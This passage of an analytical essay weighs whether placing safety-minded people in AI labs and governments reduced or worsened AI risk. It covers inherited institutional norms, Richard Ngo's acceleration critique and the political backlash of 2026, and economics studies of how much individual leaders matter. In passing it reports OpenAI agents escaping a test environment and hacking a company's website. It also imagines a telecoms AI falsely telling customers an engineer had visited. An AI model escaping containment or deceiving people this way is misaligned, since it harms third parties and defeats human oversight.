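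If competition were strong enough to make a lab's chief executive irrelevant, it would make the lab's norms irrelevant too, because a company slowed down by its customs would lose just as surely as one slowed down by its boss. This creates a tension in the case that institutions decide, since norms can only decide outcomes where competition leaves some slack, and an individual might use that slack as well.

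### The norms that labs and officials inherited

Frontier labs are young, but the people who run them brought habits from software start-ups, investment and academic science. Officials who deal with AI work under much older rules. Each of these norms can raise the risk of a catastrophe in some circumstances and lower it in others:

| Inherited norm | How it can raise the risk | How it can lower the risk |
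|---|---|---|
| Start-up speed | Managers release a model before anyone has tested it properly | Small teams can build safeguards without waiting for permission |
| Duty to investors | Leaders feel they must justify any delay that loses revenue | Leaders avoid releases that could bring lawsuits or a scandal |
| Scientific openness | Researchers publish methods that careless groups can copy | Outsiders can check the lab's claims and find faults |
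| Civil-service neutrality | Worried officials keep their views to themselves | Officials refuse to change test results to suit a minister |
| National-security secrecy | The public and other labs never learn of a danger | Dangerous findings and stolen models are harder to obtain |
| Deference to the president | One order can undo years of safety work | Officials and generals can't easily use AI to take power for themselves |

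Inherited norms matter when judging who deserves credit for an outcome. If a safety-minded official refuses a minister's request to tone down an alarming test result, most of the credit may belong to the norm of neutrality. Such norms can be very strong, like the one against using nuclear weapons.

Norms can also conflict. A researcher who discovers a dangerous capability might publish the finding, as a scientist would, or restrict access to it, as a security official would. Colleagues would accept either choice as normal, so the researcher's own judgement could decide. Safety-minded people probably have more influence in such cases than when they have to oppose a norm that everyone else accepts.

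### Norms have authors

If norms decide so much, the people who create them must matter. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the time they were founded, an effect later researchers call imprinting. An individual could therefore have a lasting influence by making a choice early enough for it to become routine.

In *The Road Taken* (1996), Baron, Burton and Hannan tested a version of this idea on 100 young technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. They interviewed founders and others who had helped set up the companies, and asked about what was supposed to keep employees there, how managers would control the work, and what they looked for in recruits. The answers fell into four models, which the researchers called star, factory, engineering and commitment. A star company, for example, recruits exceptional people and gives them a lot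 of freedom. The founder's model helped predict which personnel policies a company later adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed its first full-time personnel manager.

The project eventually followed 167 companies, according to *Commitment Counts* in MIT Sloan Management Review. A later paper from the project, *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), found that more employees left when companies abandoned the founder's model. Another, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), argues that changing the model destabilises a young company more than replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider, because the model is more central to the company's identity.

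If safety norms behave like personnel policies, a lab whose founders worried about AI might stay careful under a successor who didn't. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. A careful successor to careless founders would face the same inertia. People who want to change a lab's behaviour would therefore be most useful when it is writing its first rules, and much less useful in the same job ten years later.

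The comparison has limits, since a rule about delaying a profitable product may be harder to keep than a rule about whom to hire. Founders and chief executives told researchers that companies sometimes abandoned even their personnel models for tighter controls under pressure from investors, especially when money was short (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007). Frontier labs need enormous amounts of money, so their founders' norms may face this pressure more often than most.

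Institutions may also shape founders' ideas. In a solo paper on the Stanford companies, Burton argues that founders draw on templates from the surrounding culture. The founder of an AI lab might copy a start-up, a university laboratory or a charity, each with norms the founder did not invent. But the founder still chooses among them, and that choice could have large effects. March and Olsen accept that small interventions at the right moment can sometimes change the course of history, but they add that the results may not match what anyone intended.

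### Two explanations of one delay

If institutions decide outcomes, a new chief executive should change a lab's behaviour very little while its competitors, investors and rules stay the same. Labs with different founding ideals should grow more alike as they come to depend on the same sources of money. Policies should change more often after accidents, new laws or market shifts than after appointments. The exceptions should mostly be founders, leaders who bypassed the usual selection process and face few constraints, and people who help to write a rule before anyone has got used to a different one.

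Suppose a lab's head of safety objects to a release and the lab delays it by three months. A supporter of placement would credit the head of safety, but someone who thinks institutions decide would ask whether the lab's policy already required more tests, whether its nearest competitor was more than three months behind, and whether the previous head of safety had won similar delays. If all three are true, almost anyone in the job would probably have got the same result. A delay that no rule required and that made the lab lose its lead would be much better evidence that individual placement matters.

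If the head of safety then left and the lab kept delaying risky releases, one side would conclude that the head of safety had created a norm, and the other that the lab had never needed that particular person.

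## The case that placement did harm

The charge that placement did harm is more serious than the charge that it failed, which would mean only that the people who tried it wasted part of their careers. The alleged harms are that placement helped the labs and that it provoked a political reaction. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

### How safety research advanced the frontier

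*What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026) sets out, lab by lab, the charge that these placements accelerated AI development. Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he is partly describing himself and former colleagues.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, while capabilities researchers try to make them more powerful. According to Ngo, the alignment community meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but instead it helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push towards AI as generally capable as humans, in the name of safety. He calls this pessimization, meaning that people produce the opposite of their stated goal.

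Much of his account concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give more of the kind people preferred. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a way for humans to supervise AI on tasks too hard to check directly, and they saw RLHF as a step towards that. At OpenAI the work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, so a technique that safety researchers had championed made a small model more useful than a much larger one.

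Ngo describes similar cases at all three labs:

| Work | Safety reason people gave | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up from GPT-1 to GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Researchers need a model strong enough to discuss human values with | Far larger language models |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Human feedback is a first step towards supervising stronger AI | Techniques behind ChatGPT |
| WebGPT, which could browse the internet (OpenAI) | A model that can look things up will be more honest | Much of ChatGPT's code |
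| Gopher and Sparrow (DeepMind) | Language models are a safer route than agents that learn by trial and error | Groundwork for Gemini |
| Papers on a general-purpose assistant (Anthropic) | Researchers need an assistant before they can study how to make one helpful, honest and harmless | The predecessor of Claude |

The published papers support much of this, but Ngo relies on memory and conversation for his claims about people's private motives. He retracted a claim that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on scaling. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, which makes the researchers look less like one group with one plan.

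Christiano also disputes how much RLHF mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against him, because raters preferred a smaller model trained with RLHF to a larger one trained in roughly the way Christiano describes. But Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters, so their preference probably overstates its usefulness.

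Ngo is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that acceleration was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably work out consequences on that scale. His objection is serious even if the acceleration turns out to be harmless, because placement depends on the judgement of the people in the posts.

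### The reasons insiders gave

One justification was the "overhang", a stock of easy improvements nobody has made yet. If researchers leave them alone, the argument goes, someone will later make them all at once, and AI will improve too abruptly for anyone to adapt. Christiano argued similarly that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up faster.

Ngo replies that progress takes time and builds on itself, so doing some of it early normally brings the rest forward too. The overhang argument works only if some other input, such as the supply of chips, holds progress back later. He complains that people in AI safety have found reasons to speed up almost every such input, until hardly anything was left to hold progress back.

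Insiders also said that someone else would do the work if they didn't. Ngo answers that this other person was most likely an alignment researcher at another lab who was saying the same thing. This is a problem for judging individuals by their counterfactual effect, because each person's effect can be close to zero even when the group's effect is large. If three labs are each about to release a chatbot, every team can truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing, yet all three holding back might delay chatbots by years.

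A commenter on Ngo's essay accused insiders of "accounting fraud" because they take credit for the good they do but treat the harm as inevitable. The complaint is fair against anyone who does that. A safety researcher who discounts a product's harm because a rival would build the same thing next month should also ask whether the rival would have hired someone to make it safe.

Safety researchers also go unrewarded for withholding ideas that would make AI more capable. Jan Kulveit, whose Prague research group studies the alignment of complex systems, recalled that in early 2023 its members saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and didn't write them up. He says they got almost no credit for this, and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. If that is typical, the safety researchers with the most prominent posts will tend to be those who did not withhold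 such ideas.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise advanced AI, replied to Ngo in detail. He conceded that many of Ngo's examples did make AI more commercially valuable and that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to nil. Today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they reason in text that people can read and monitor, and they help somewhat with safety work. Marks thinks all of this could easily have gone worse. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck, and neither could show how much of it safety researchers had caused.

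They came closest to agreement over an analogy. Marks compared some safety work to that of an engineer who improves a weapon's aim to spare civilians, knowing that the army will also fight better. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to imaginary campaigners who foresee the First World War, take jobs in weapons research to make the war less terrible, and produce targeting so precise that it attracts hundreds of billions of dollars to the arms industry.

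Whether the early work improved safety depends partly on what companies would have done later. One commenter argued that companies will fix any fault that puts customers off, so fixing it early only leaves less time to work on dangers that customers never notice. Another replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix long before it is obvious enough for the world to pause AI development. If no pause is coming, fixing faults early is more valuable.

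### Lending a lab a good name

An older argument is that respected safety staff make a lab look safer, even if their research never improves a product. That may help the lab recruit engineers, raise money and reassure politicians. The same objection applies to donors, including Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described how this could work in the comments on Ngo's essay. Around 2018, researchers asked about existential risk were advised to call such fears science fiction and to say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because a team of experts was building it. The commenter says that months of internal pressure loosened this policy, and that the resistance came from middle managers rather than from the top.

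Marks restated the argument as it might apply to him. A recruiter could tell an engineer that building more powerful models at Anthropic indirectly supports safety research like Marks's, even if Marks thinks the engineer's job is bad for the world. Marks said the argument made a lot of sense, but he declined to publicly disown the label "AI safety" because he prefers to speak only about technical matters he knows well.

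Staff can also add to a lab's credibility by not criticising it publicly. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and thinks people took Christiano's good predictions as a point in favour of the company's strategy.

The DeepMind recollection shows a company using its safety team to deflect questions. It doesn't show that anyone believed the answer, or that an investor or regulator would have acted differently without that answer. Staff can also take away the credibility they give a company, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning.

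### A history without the worriers

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, answers the acceleration charge by imagining a world in which nobody took advanced AI seriously. In that world, Eliezer Yudkowsky never influences the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI, and neither those companies nor Anthropic exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs slowly develop language models as dull business software, and most people first hear of them in 2025.

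Developers in this world see little reason to pay for training on human preferences, so the models are blunt and unpredictable. A telecoms company's AI learns to close complaints by telling customers an engineer has already visited. A hospital's AI writes discharge plans in jargon that nurses copy without fully understanding. Companies respond to each failure by adding dashboards and keep using the models. Then the big firms discover larger models work much better, and by early 2027 they are spending billions on them, using newer and more plentiful chips. AI arrives somewhat later than in our world but improves faster, and almost nobody is studying how to control it.

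Manheim says that a story is not evidence. He offers his as an alternative to a default he considers equally fictional, in which a world without safety-minded labs has more time. His story assumes that other companies discover the value of scale within a few years and that cheap chips pile up in the meantime, which is the overhang argument again. It also includes a deal that spreads the most advanced chip-making technology to several firms, which has no obvious connection with whether anyone worried about AI. Finally, it assumes that nobody else ever raises the alarm, although Singer points out in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that Alan Turing was already warning about intelligent machines in the 1950s.

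Anyone who thinks safety-minded researchers did harm by accelerating AI has to assume that without them, other companies would have taken much longer to build good chatbots, and that people would have used the extra years well.

There is a further difficulty with using Manheim's story to defend placement. He removes the worry about AI along with the jobs, whereas the critics of placement mostly want people to go on worrying and work somewhere else. With invented dates, the three possibilities might look like this:

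| What worried people do | Serious safety work begins | Dangerous AI arrives | Years to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the labs | 2015 | 2030 | 15 |
| Stay outside the labs | 2015 | 2034 | 19 |
| Don't exist until late | 2032 | 2034 | 2 |

If these dates are right, the safety movement gave the world 13 more years to prepare, and its decision to join the labs lost four. Manheim could therefore be right that the movement helped, even if Ngo is right that taking jobs in the labs did harm. Joining the labs might still have been worth losing four years, because researchers inside a lab can study advanced models that outsiders may never see, but Manheim offers a different defence.

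### Seeking power and provoking resistance

In 2024, while he still worked at OpenAI, Ngo made a separate argument that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers people who share its worries for jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and models from public release.

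He thought it did this more than most advocacy groups for three reasons. Its members judge actions by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. They feel that time is short and that others won't act. And they focus on a fairly uniform elite.

Outsiders can't see a movement's motives, so they often judge it by whether it is gaining power and resist it if it is. Ngo pointed to hostile journalism, complaints about billionaire philanthropy, and the rise of a rival movement that wants AI developed quickly and openly. He expected the struggle to get rougher as control of AI became more valuable and people more skilled at such struggles joined in.

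He recommended work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people and preventing any group from gaining too much power through AI. He also thought it was becoming less important that decision-makers already worry about AI and more important that they are competent, since competent people would come to worry as the evidence grew. If so, a programme that selects people who are already worried about AI is selecting for a trait that will soon be common, and it attracts suspicion by doing so.

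Some commenters objected that this was odd coming from an employee of OpenAI, a company they saw as seeking more power than any campaign group, and Ngo added a disclosure. Another said the comparison with other movements rested on impressions, since environmental groups also want to reorganise society and court elites. That seems right, as Ngo offered no measurements. Others distinguished between taking power and asking an elected government to use its own. A grant-maker that lobbies for a law is asking the government to act, but one that funds the staff who advise on the law is harder to classify.

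For placement, the most important objection is that some resistance was inevitable. Environmentalists meet opposition because they ask polluters to pay, and a humbler movement that asked for the same thing would meet it too. Likewise, anyone who wants to slow AI down threatens the income of companies that sell chips and models. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) names Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the executives who have played down fears of runaway AI. They would have had reason to do so even if no effective altruist had ever held a government post.

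### Influence without a mandate

Politico brought the complaint about placement to a wide audience in October 2023 with a report on Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows. Critics told Politico that this network was steering lawmakers to focus on speculative catastrophes and to favour licensing rules that might protect the largest labs from competition.

Some of these critics studied present harms, such as biased algorithms, and argued that concern about human extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. This could well happen in a congressional office with one AI adviser and a short list of bills. To show that it did, someone would need to find a measure on bias or surveillance that lost its place to one on catastrophe. But alarm about catastrophe may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI of any kind.

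Critics on the right object more to who rules. Scribner reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's White House AI adviser, describes a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations that he says push for rules that would handicap America. According to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir compared the AI safety movement to a Marxist-Leninist vanguard, a small group that claims special knowledge of the future and restrains everyone else for their own good. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, a partisan newsletter article, argues that people who think they can calculate the right moral answer come to believe they are entitled to override constitutional processes.

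Dossier was attacking Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier that turns down a contract hasn't overridden the constitution, and the government can buy from someone else. The complaint is stronger when applied to placing staff. Voters can remove a senator, but they have no say over the foundation that pays the senator's AI adviser. Other foundations and industries also pay for expertise in Washington, but the practice being common doesn't make it democratic.

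### The campaign of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's website. Singer recounts that in September, three days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown.

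The administration responded within days. On 14 September, Trump told Huang that AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Around the same time, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of the president saluting. Emil Michael, a department under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a dystopian ideology. By 17 September, when *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the campaign, the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

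The following week a memo began to circulate inside the White House. According to Curi and Caputo, it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The adviser described EA as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that put foreigners, shrimp and possible machine minds ahead of Americans. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the network's builders and called their family and professional connections "the Anthropic knot". The adviser also brought up abortion and veganism, without tying either to Dario Amodei.

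Anthropic was already trying to distance itself from effective altruism. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, had said that EA was not a theme of the organisation. This made little difference to Trump's allies, who saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics as well as his warnings. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president, and one explained that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

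The Stanford Review, a student publication, accuses effective altruists of planning the whole alarm in advance. It infers a plan from timing, donations and friendships, noting, for example, that the leaders of several groups involved have old accounts on the EA Forum, and that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before Coxon's own post. The interview's timing suggests that someone prepared the publicity, as people usually do for an important announcement. Nothing in the article shows that effective altruists directed 1,300 lab employees to sign a letter calling for a slowdown, or that the four chief executives were following a plan. People who had worried about AI for ten years, knew one another and then saw AI agents hack a company would probably have left much the same evidence, even without a plan.

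### Whether the attacks worked

Trump still included Amodei in a voluntary accord that the two signed with several other technology executives at the White House on 29 September, five days after news of the memo broke. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists its main terms. Each company would adopt strong internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

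The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to, and critics called the language vague. The concession to safety advocates was small and unenforceable, and AP reports that on the same day Trump publicly rejected what they had asked for, saying he would not support guardrails or other limits on AI.

Public concern did not fall either. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. A single poll can't show a trend, and the campaign coincided with events that could alarm people, including OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The attacks might have calmed some people, but fewer than the news frightened.

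Curi and Caputo say AI safety was by then a bipartisan issue in Congress. The Stanford Review itself mentions that a Democrat and a Republican each introduced an AI safety bill on 23 July, though it treats Anthropic's donations to both as suspicious. But introducing a bill commits a legislator to very little, and these bills came before the campaign. Votes after September would be better evidence of whether the attacks had frightened Republicans away.

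Placement probably caused little of this reaction. The administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market, and it would have had both fears without effective altruists. But the movement's network of jobs, grants and marriages gave the adviser material for the memo. The alarm would have been harder to dismiss as the work of a sect if the people raising it had no ties to one another.

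### Comparing the cost with the gain

The reaction matters mainly if it prevents something valuable, such as a law or a treaty. If placements have lowered the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and a strong safety law would lower it by another ten, then a reaction that cut the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points would cancel the whole gain. If companies and rivalry with China would have caused 15 of those 20 points anyway, placement is responsible for the other five, which add half a percentage point of risk. Placement would then still have lowered risk overall, before counting any harm from acceleration.

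Nobody knows how much harm placement has done, but some evidence would help. Legislators might withdraw support from a bill and privately give its EA backers as the reason. Researchers could show voters or congressional staff the same proposal under different sponsors and measure how much an EA connection reduces support. Records might show that a president who had been open to a safety measure rejected it after reading about the network behind it. The dismissal of safety-minded officials such as Collin Burns would also count if their connections were the reason and their replacements did the job worse.

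Comparing places could help separate the effect of placement from the other causes of opposition to safety laws. If politicians fight these laws just as hard where few effective altruists hold posts, their opposition is probably about money and national rivalry. If opposition is much fiercer where the movement has placed the most people, and companies there have no more at stake than elsewhere, Ngo's 2024 warning will look right.

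## What studies of leaders, officials and managers measure

Economists have measured how much an institution's behaviour depends on who holds a particular post, though not at AI labs. They have studied presidents, chief executives, managers of benefit offices and procurement officials. In most of these settings, the person in charge makes a difference, but usually a smaller one than the organisation does.

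### Why leaders are hard to study

Comparing an organisation before and after a change of leader can mislead, because leaders seldom change at random. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom than during a recession, so the economy affects who leads as well as the reverse. A company that has decided to grow by buying its rivals may hire a chief executive known for acquisitions, but it would have bought some rivals anyway. A lab's directors might appoint a cautious head of safety because they have become nervous, and the delays that follow might have happened under anyone they would have accepted.

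Researchers have two main ways to estimate how much an individual matters. They can study cases where a chance event removed a leader, or follow people who work for several organisations and see whether the same habits appear in each. The second method is less conclusive because people and their employers choose each other.

### What a share of variance means

Studies of people who move often report the share of variance due to individuals. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is: it is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose, with invented prices, that two officers each buy the same boots for two hospitals:

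| | Careful officer | Careless officer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | $85 | $95 |
| Hospital B | $105 | $115 |

The mean price is $100, and the variance of the four prices is 125. Each officer's average is $5 from the mean, which gives a variance of 25. Each hospital's average is $10 from the mean, which gives a variance of 100. The officers therefore account for 20% of the variance and the hospitals for 80%.

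These studies need people who switch organizations. If the careful officer had bought only for Hospital A and the careless one only for Hospital B, a researcher would see prices of $85 and $115 but couldn't tell how much of the $30 gap came from the officers and how much from the hospitals.

The 20% measures how much these two officers differ relative to everything else that varies, not how much of each price an officer controls. If both had learned the same habits, their share would be zero, even though each still had full control of the purchase. A low share can therefore mean either that the people in a job have little power or that they are all alike.

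Some studies use the standard deviation instead, which is the square root of the variance. This makes the same influence look larger. In the boots example, the officers account for 20% of the variance, but their standard deviation is 45% of the total standard deviation. Researchers also use the standard deviation to describe quality. In a bell-shaped distribution, a leader one standard deviation above average is better than about five leaders in six.

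### Heads of state who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied leaders whose terms ended by chance. Of the 1,108 national leaders in their data, which covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, mostly heart disease, cancer and air crashes. They had enough economic data for 57 of these deaths. They excluded assassinations because the unrest that leads to an assassination may also affect the economy.

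For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth rates vary a lot anyway, so they tested whether growth changed more around these deaths than at other times. The variance of the change was 31% higher than normal. From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make an economy roughly 16% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be.

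The statistical evidence is moderate. If leaders made no difference, one test would give a result at least this strong about 6% of the time and the other about 2%. The effect disappeared when the researchers dated each death five or six years too early, as expected if the deaths caused it.

The effect on growth came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a leader who was one standard deviation better raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. Growth changed no more than usual after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. The effect was especially clear for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect it for the 15 who ruled with parties. These groups are small, but the pattern fits the idea that leaders matter most where they face few constraints.

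Constraints limit good leaders as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. Similarly, a lab board that can overrule a reckless chief executive can also overrule one who wants to give up a year's revenue for safety.

Another possible explanation for the result in democracies is that successive leaders are similar. The method detects a leader's influence only if the successor behaves differently, and leader filtration theory predicts that careful selection produces similar successors. Under either explanation, replacing one ordinary democratic leader with another has little effect on growth. But an unusual person who somehow got the job could still change a great deal if the cause is similarity rather than constraints,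 which would limit that person too.

In a later study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Assassins may choose unstable times, but whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck. According to Reason's *Kill Joy*, the study covered 298 attempts from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Some of that difference may come from the failed attempts rather than the deaths, because an autocrat who survives may become more repressive. The effect was again smaller in democracies, as the title of History News Network's *Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies* indicates.

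*Leader Value Added*, a later paper by Easterly and Pennings (2020), estimated the contributions of individual leaders to economic growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Their summary in *Our Research*, the index of New York University's development institute DRI, describes average growth during a leader's tenure as mostly uninformative about what that leader contributed. Mozambique's economy, for example, shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986, but this contrast may be weaker evidence against Machel than it looks.

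Researchers can therefore know that leaders matter in general without knowing which ones did. The same problem applies to insiders at AI labs, where there is far less data. If a lab behaves well during the three years someone runs its safety team, that is weak evidence that this person caused it.

### Executives who change companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. Their data covered about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999. They first predicted each company's decisions from its usual behaviour, the year and facts such as its size and cash flow. Then they added the identities of the executives and checked how much more of the variation they could explain. The average gain was just over four percentage points, but it varied a lot between decisions:

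| What the researchers tried to explain | Explained without executives | Explained with executives |
|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Profits relative to interest owed | 31% | 41% |
| Research spending | 78% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |
| Level of debt | 39% | 41% |

Executives who bought many companies in one job tended to buy many in the next, but they seemed to have little influence over debt levels. Delaying the release of an AI model is probably more like an acquisition, since it comes up only occasionally and depends on senior people's judgement.

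Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured what executives cause, because companies do not choose executives at random and boards may pick people whose style suits a change they already want. They also say that companies may look outside for managers with unusually strong styles. About half the chief executives in one of their data sources had been promoted from within, and they may have had less distinctive effects.

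Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) later used the same method in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*. They found that the identity of top managers also helps explain how exposed a company is to risks that affect the whole market, though this finding is open to the same doubt about cause.

*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) is a study of how chief executives spend their time. Companies that hired "leaders", who held high-level meetings with several departments, did better than those that hired "managers", who met people from core departments one at a time. But the difference came from mismatches between executives and companies, so a "leader" was not the better choice for every company. New chief executives also took three years to make a difference. If people in lesser posts need a similar time, a policy fellowship of a year or two may end before its holder has achieved much.

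### Officials who follow the same rules

Studies of officials separate the person from the organisation more convincingly. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, examined 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016. They used software to sort the contracts by wording so they could compare prices for the same goods. Russian procurement officers change jobs often and some buy for several bodies at once, so each officer worked with about five organisations on average, and each organisation with about five officers.

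When an organisation switched from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best quarter, the prices it paid fell by 18% on average. Prices had not been falling before the switch, which makes it less likely that the organisation was already improving. Good officers attracted more bidders. By contrast, an officer buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov rejected a supplier whose application omitted the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price.

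Best and colleagues report that officers and organisations together account for 39% of the variation in prices. This is a ratio of standard deviations, so it looks larger than a share of variance would. The separate figures are 21% for officers and 26% for organisations. Squaring all three gives shares of variance of about 15% jointly, 4% for officers and 7% for organisations. The joint share is more than the sum of the other two because better officers tended to work for better organisations. In a 2018 draft, Best and colleagues put the joint figure at 60% rather than 39%, so any single percentage of this kind is approximate.

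Even 4% of the variance can be worth a lot of money. By the study's estimate, raising the worst quarter of officers to the level of those at the 75th percentile would save 4.6% of Russia's procurement spending, or about $4 billion a year. The benefit of a better person depends on both how much people differ and what is at stake, which is why the counterfactual formula multiplies by V.

They also found that the same rule had different effects depending on who applied it. Russia sometimes favoured domestic goods by paying winning suppliers of foreign goods only 85% of their bid. This cut prices by 12% among the least effective quarter of officials and by 0.7% among the most effective quarter. The rule attracted new bidders, but the most effective officials were already attracting plenty. An AI safety rule might likewise have the most effect at a careless lab, provided the lab followed it, and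 little effect at a lab whose staff already did what the rule required.

*Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia 2022) found that a manager one standard deviation better raised an office's productivity by 10% at Italy's social security agency, where managers have much less freedom than most executives. They have little power to fire anyone, a hiring freeze covered the whole period studied, and every office follows the same rules. The working-paper version followed 851 managers in 494 offices as they rotated between 2011 and 2017. It measured productivity as claims processed per worker, adjusted for difficulty. Managers accounted for 9% of the variance in productivity, about a third as much as permanent differences between offices. The comparable figure for Russian officers is 4%, not 21%.

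Most of the gain came from doing about the same work with fewer people. When a better manager arrived, more of the older staff retired. Fenizia cites anecdotes that these managers gave the most prestigious and best-paid tasks to other workers, and that some senior employees left as a result. The quality of the work did not fall, and the full gain appeared within about two quarters.

This complicates the lesson from the autocrats. The Italian managers were constrained, but they still controlled who did which task, and that was enough to affect results. Shlegeris's ten worried employees would be in a similar position, since they could not stop a release but might be able to choose what to build. A person's influence may depend less on the number of constraints than on whether they still control something useful.

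Studies of hospital managers disagree. According to Fenizia, *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Propper, Janke and Sadun, 2019) found that the chief executives of large public hospitals in England did not affect performance. But *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Otero and Muñoz, 2022) found that a reform of how Chilean public hospitals chose and paid their chief executives cut deaths in hospital by about 8%. Younger people who had studied management replaced older doctors who had not, and deaths fell in the hospitals whose new chief executives had management qualifications. Higher pay and bonuses did not explain the improvement.

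Both results could be right if English hospitals chose among similar candidates while Chile brought in a different kind of person. This explanation is a guess, because the two health systems differ in many other ways. If it is right, a programme that brings new kinds of people into a profession should achieve more than one that helps a good candidate beat an almost identical one.

### Working for someone you disagree with

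*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) combines US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. It examines officials who are politically at odds with their president, a mismatch similar to that of a safety-minded person at a careless lab. Political appointees came and went with the president's party, but the career civil service showed no such cycle, so at any time many career officials were working for a president from the other party. A safety-minded person in a career post is more likely to outlast a change of president than one in a political post, but may spend years serving leaders with different aims.

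Spenkuch and colleagues compared the same procurement officers before and after the presidency changed hands to find out whether political misalignment with the president affected their work. Comparing officers with themselves rules out the explanation that one party's supporters were better at the job. When an officer and the president were misaligned, cost overruns on contracts were 8% higher than the average overrun. The evidence fits a loss of morale among misaligned officers.

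This is a problem for placement, because the people who differ most from their employers have the most to add but may also work less well. However, a penalty of this size would be small compared with the gain. In the earlier example, a safety lead who wanted to delay a release reduced risk by 3 in 10,000, before counting any downsides. If low morale made the safety lead 8% less persuasive, the reduction would fall to about 2.8 in 10,000. A safety lead who agreed with the likely replacement much more often, so that d was 0.1, would reduce risk by only 0.6 in 10,000.

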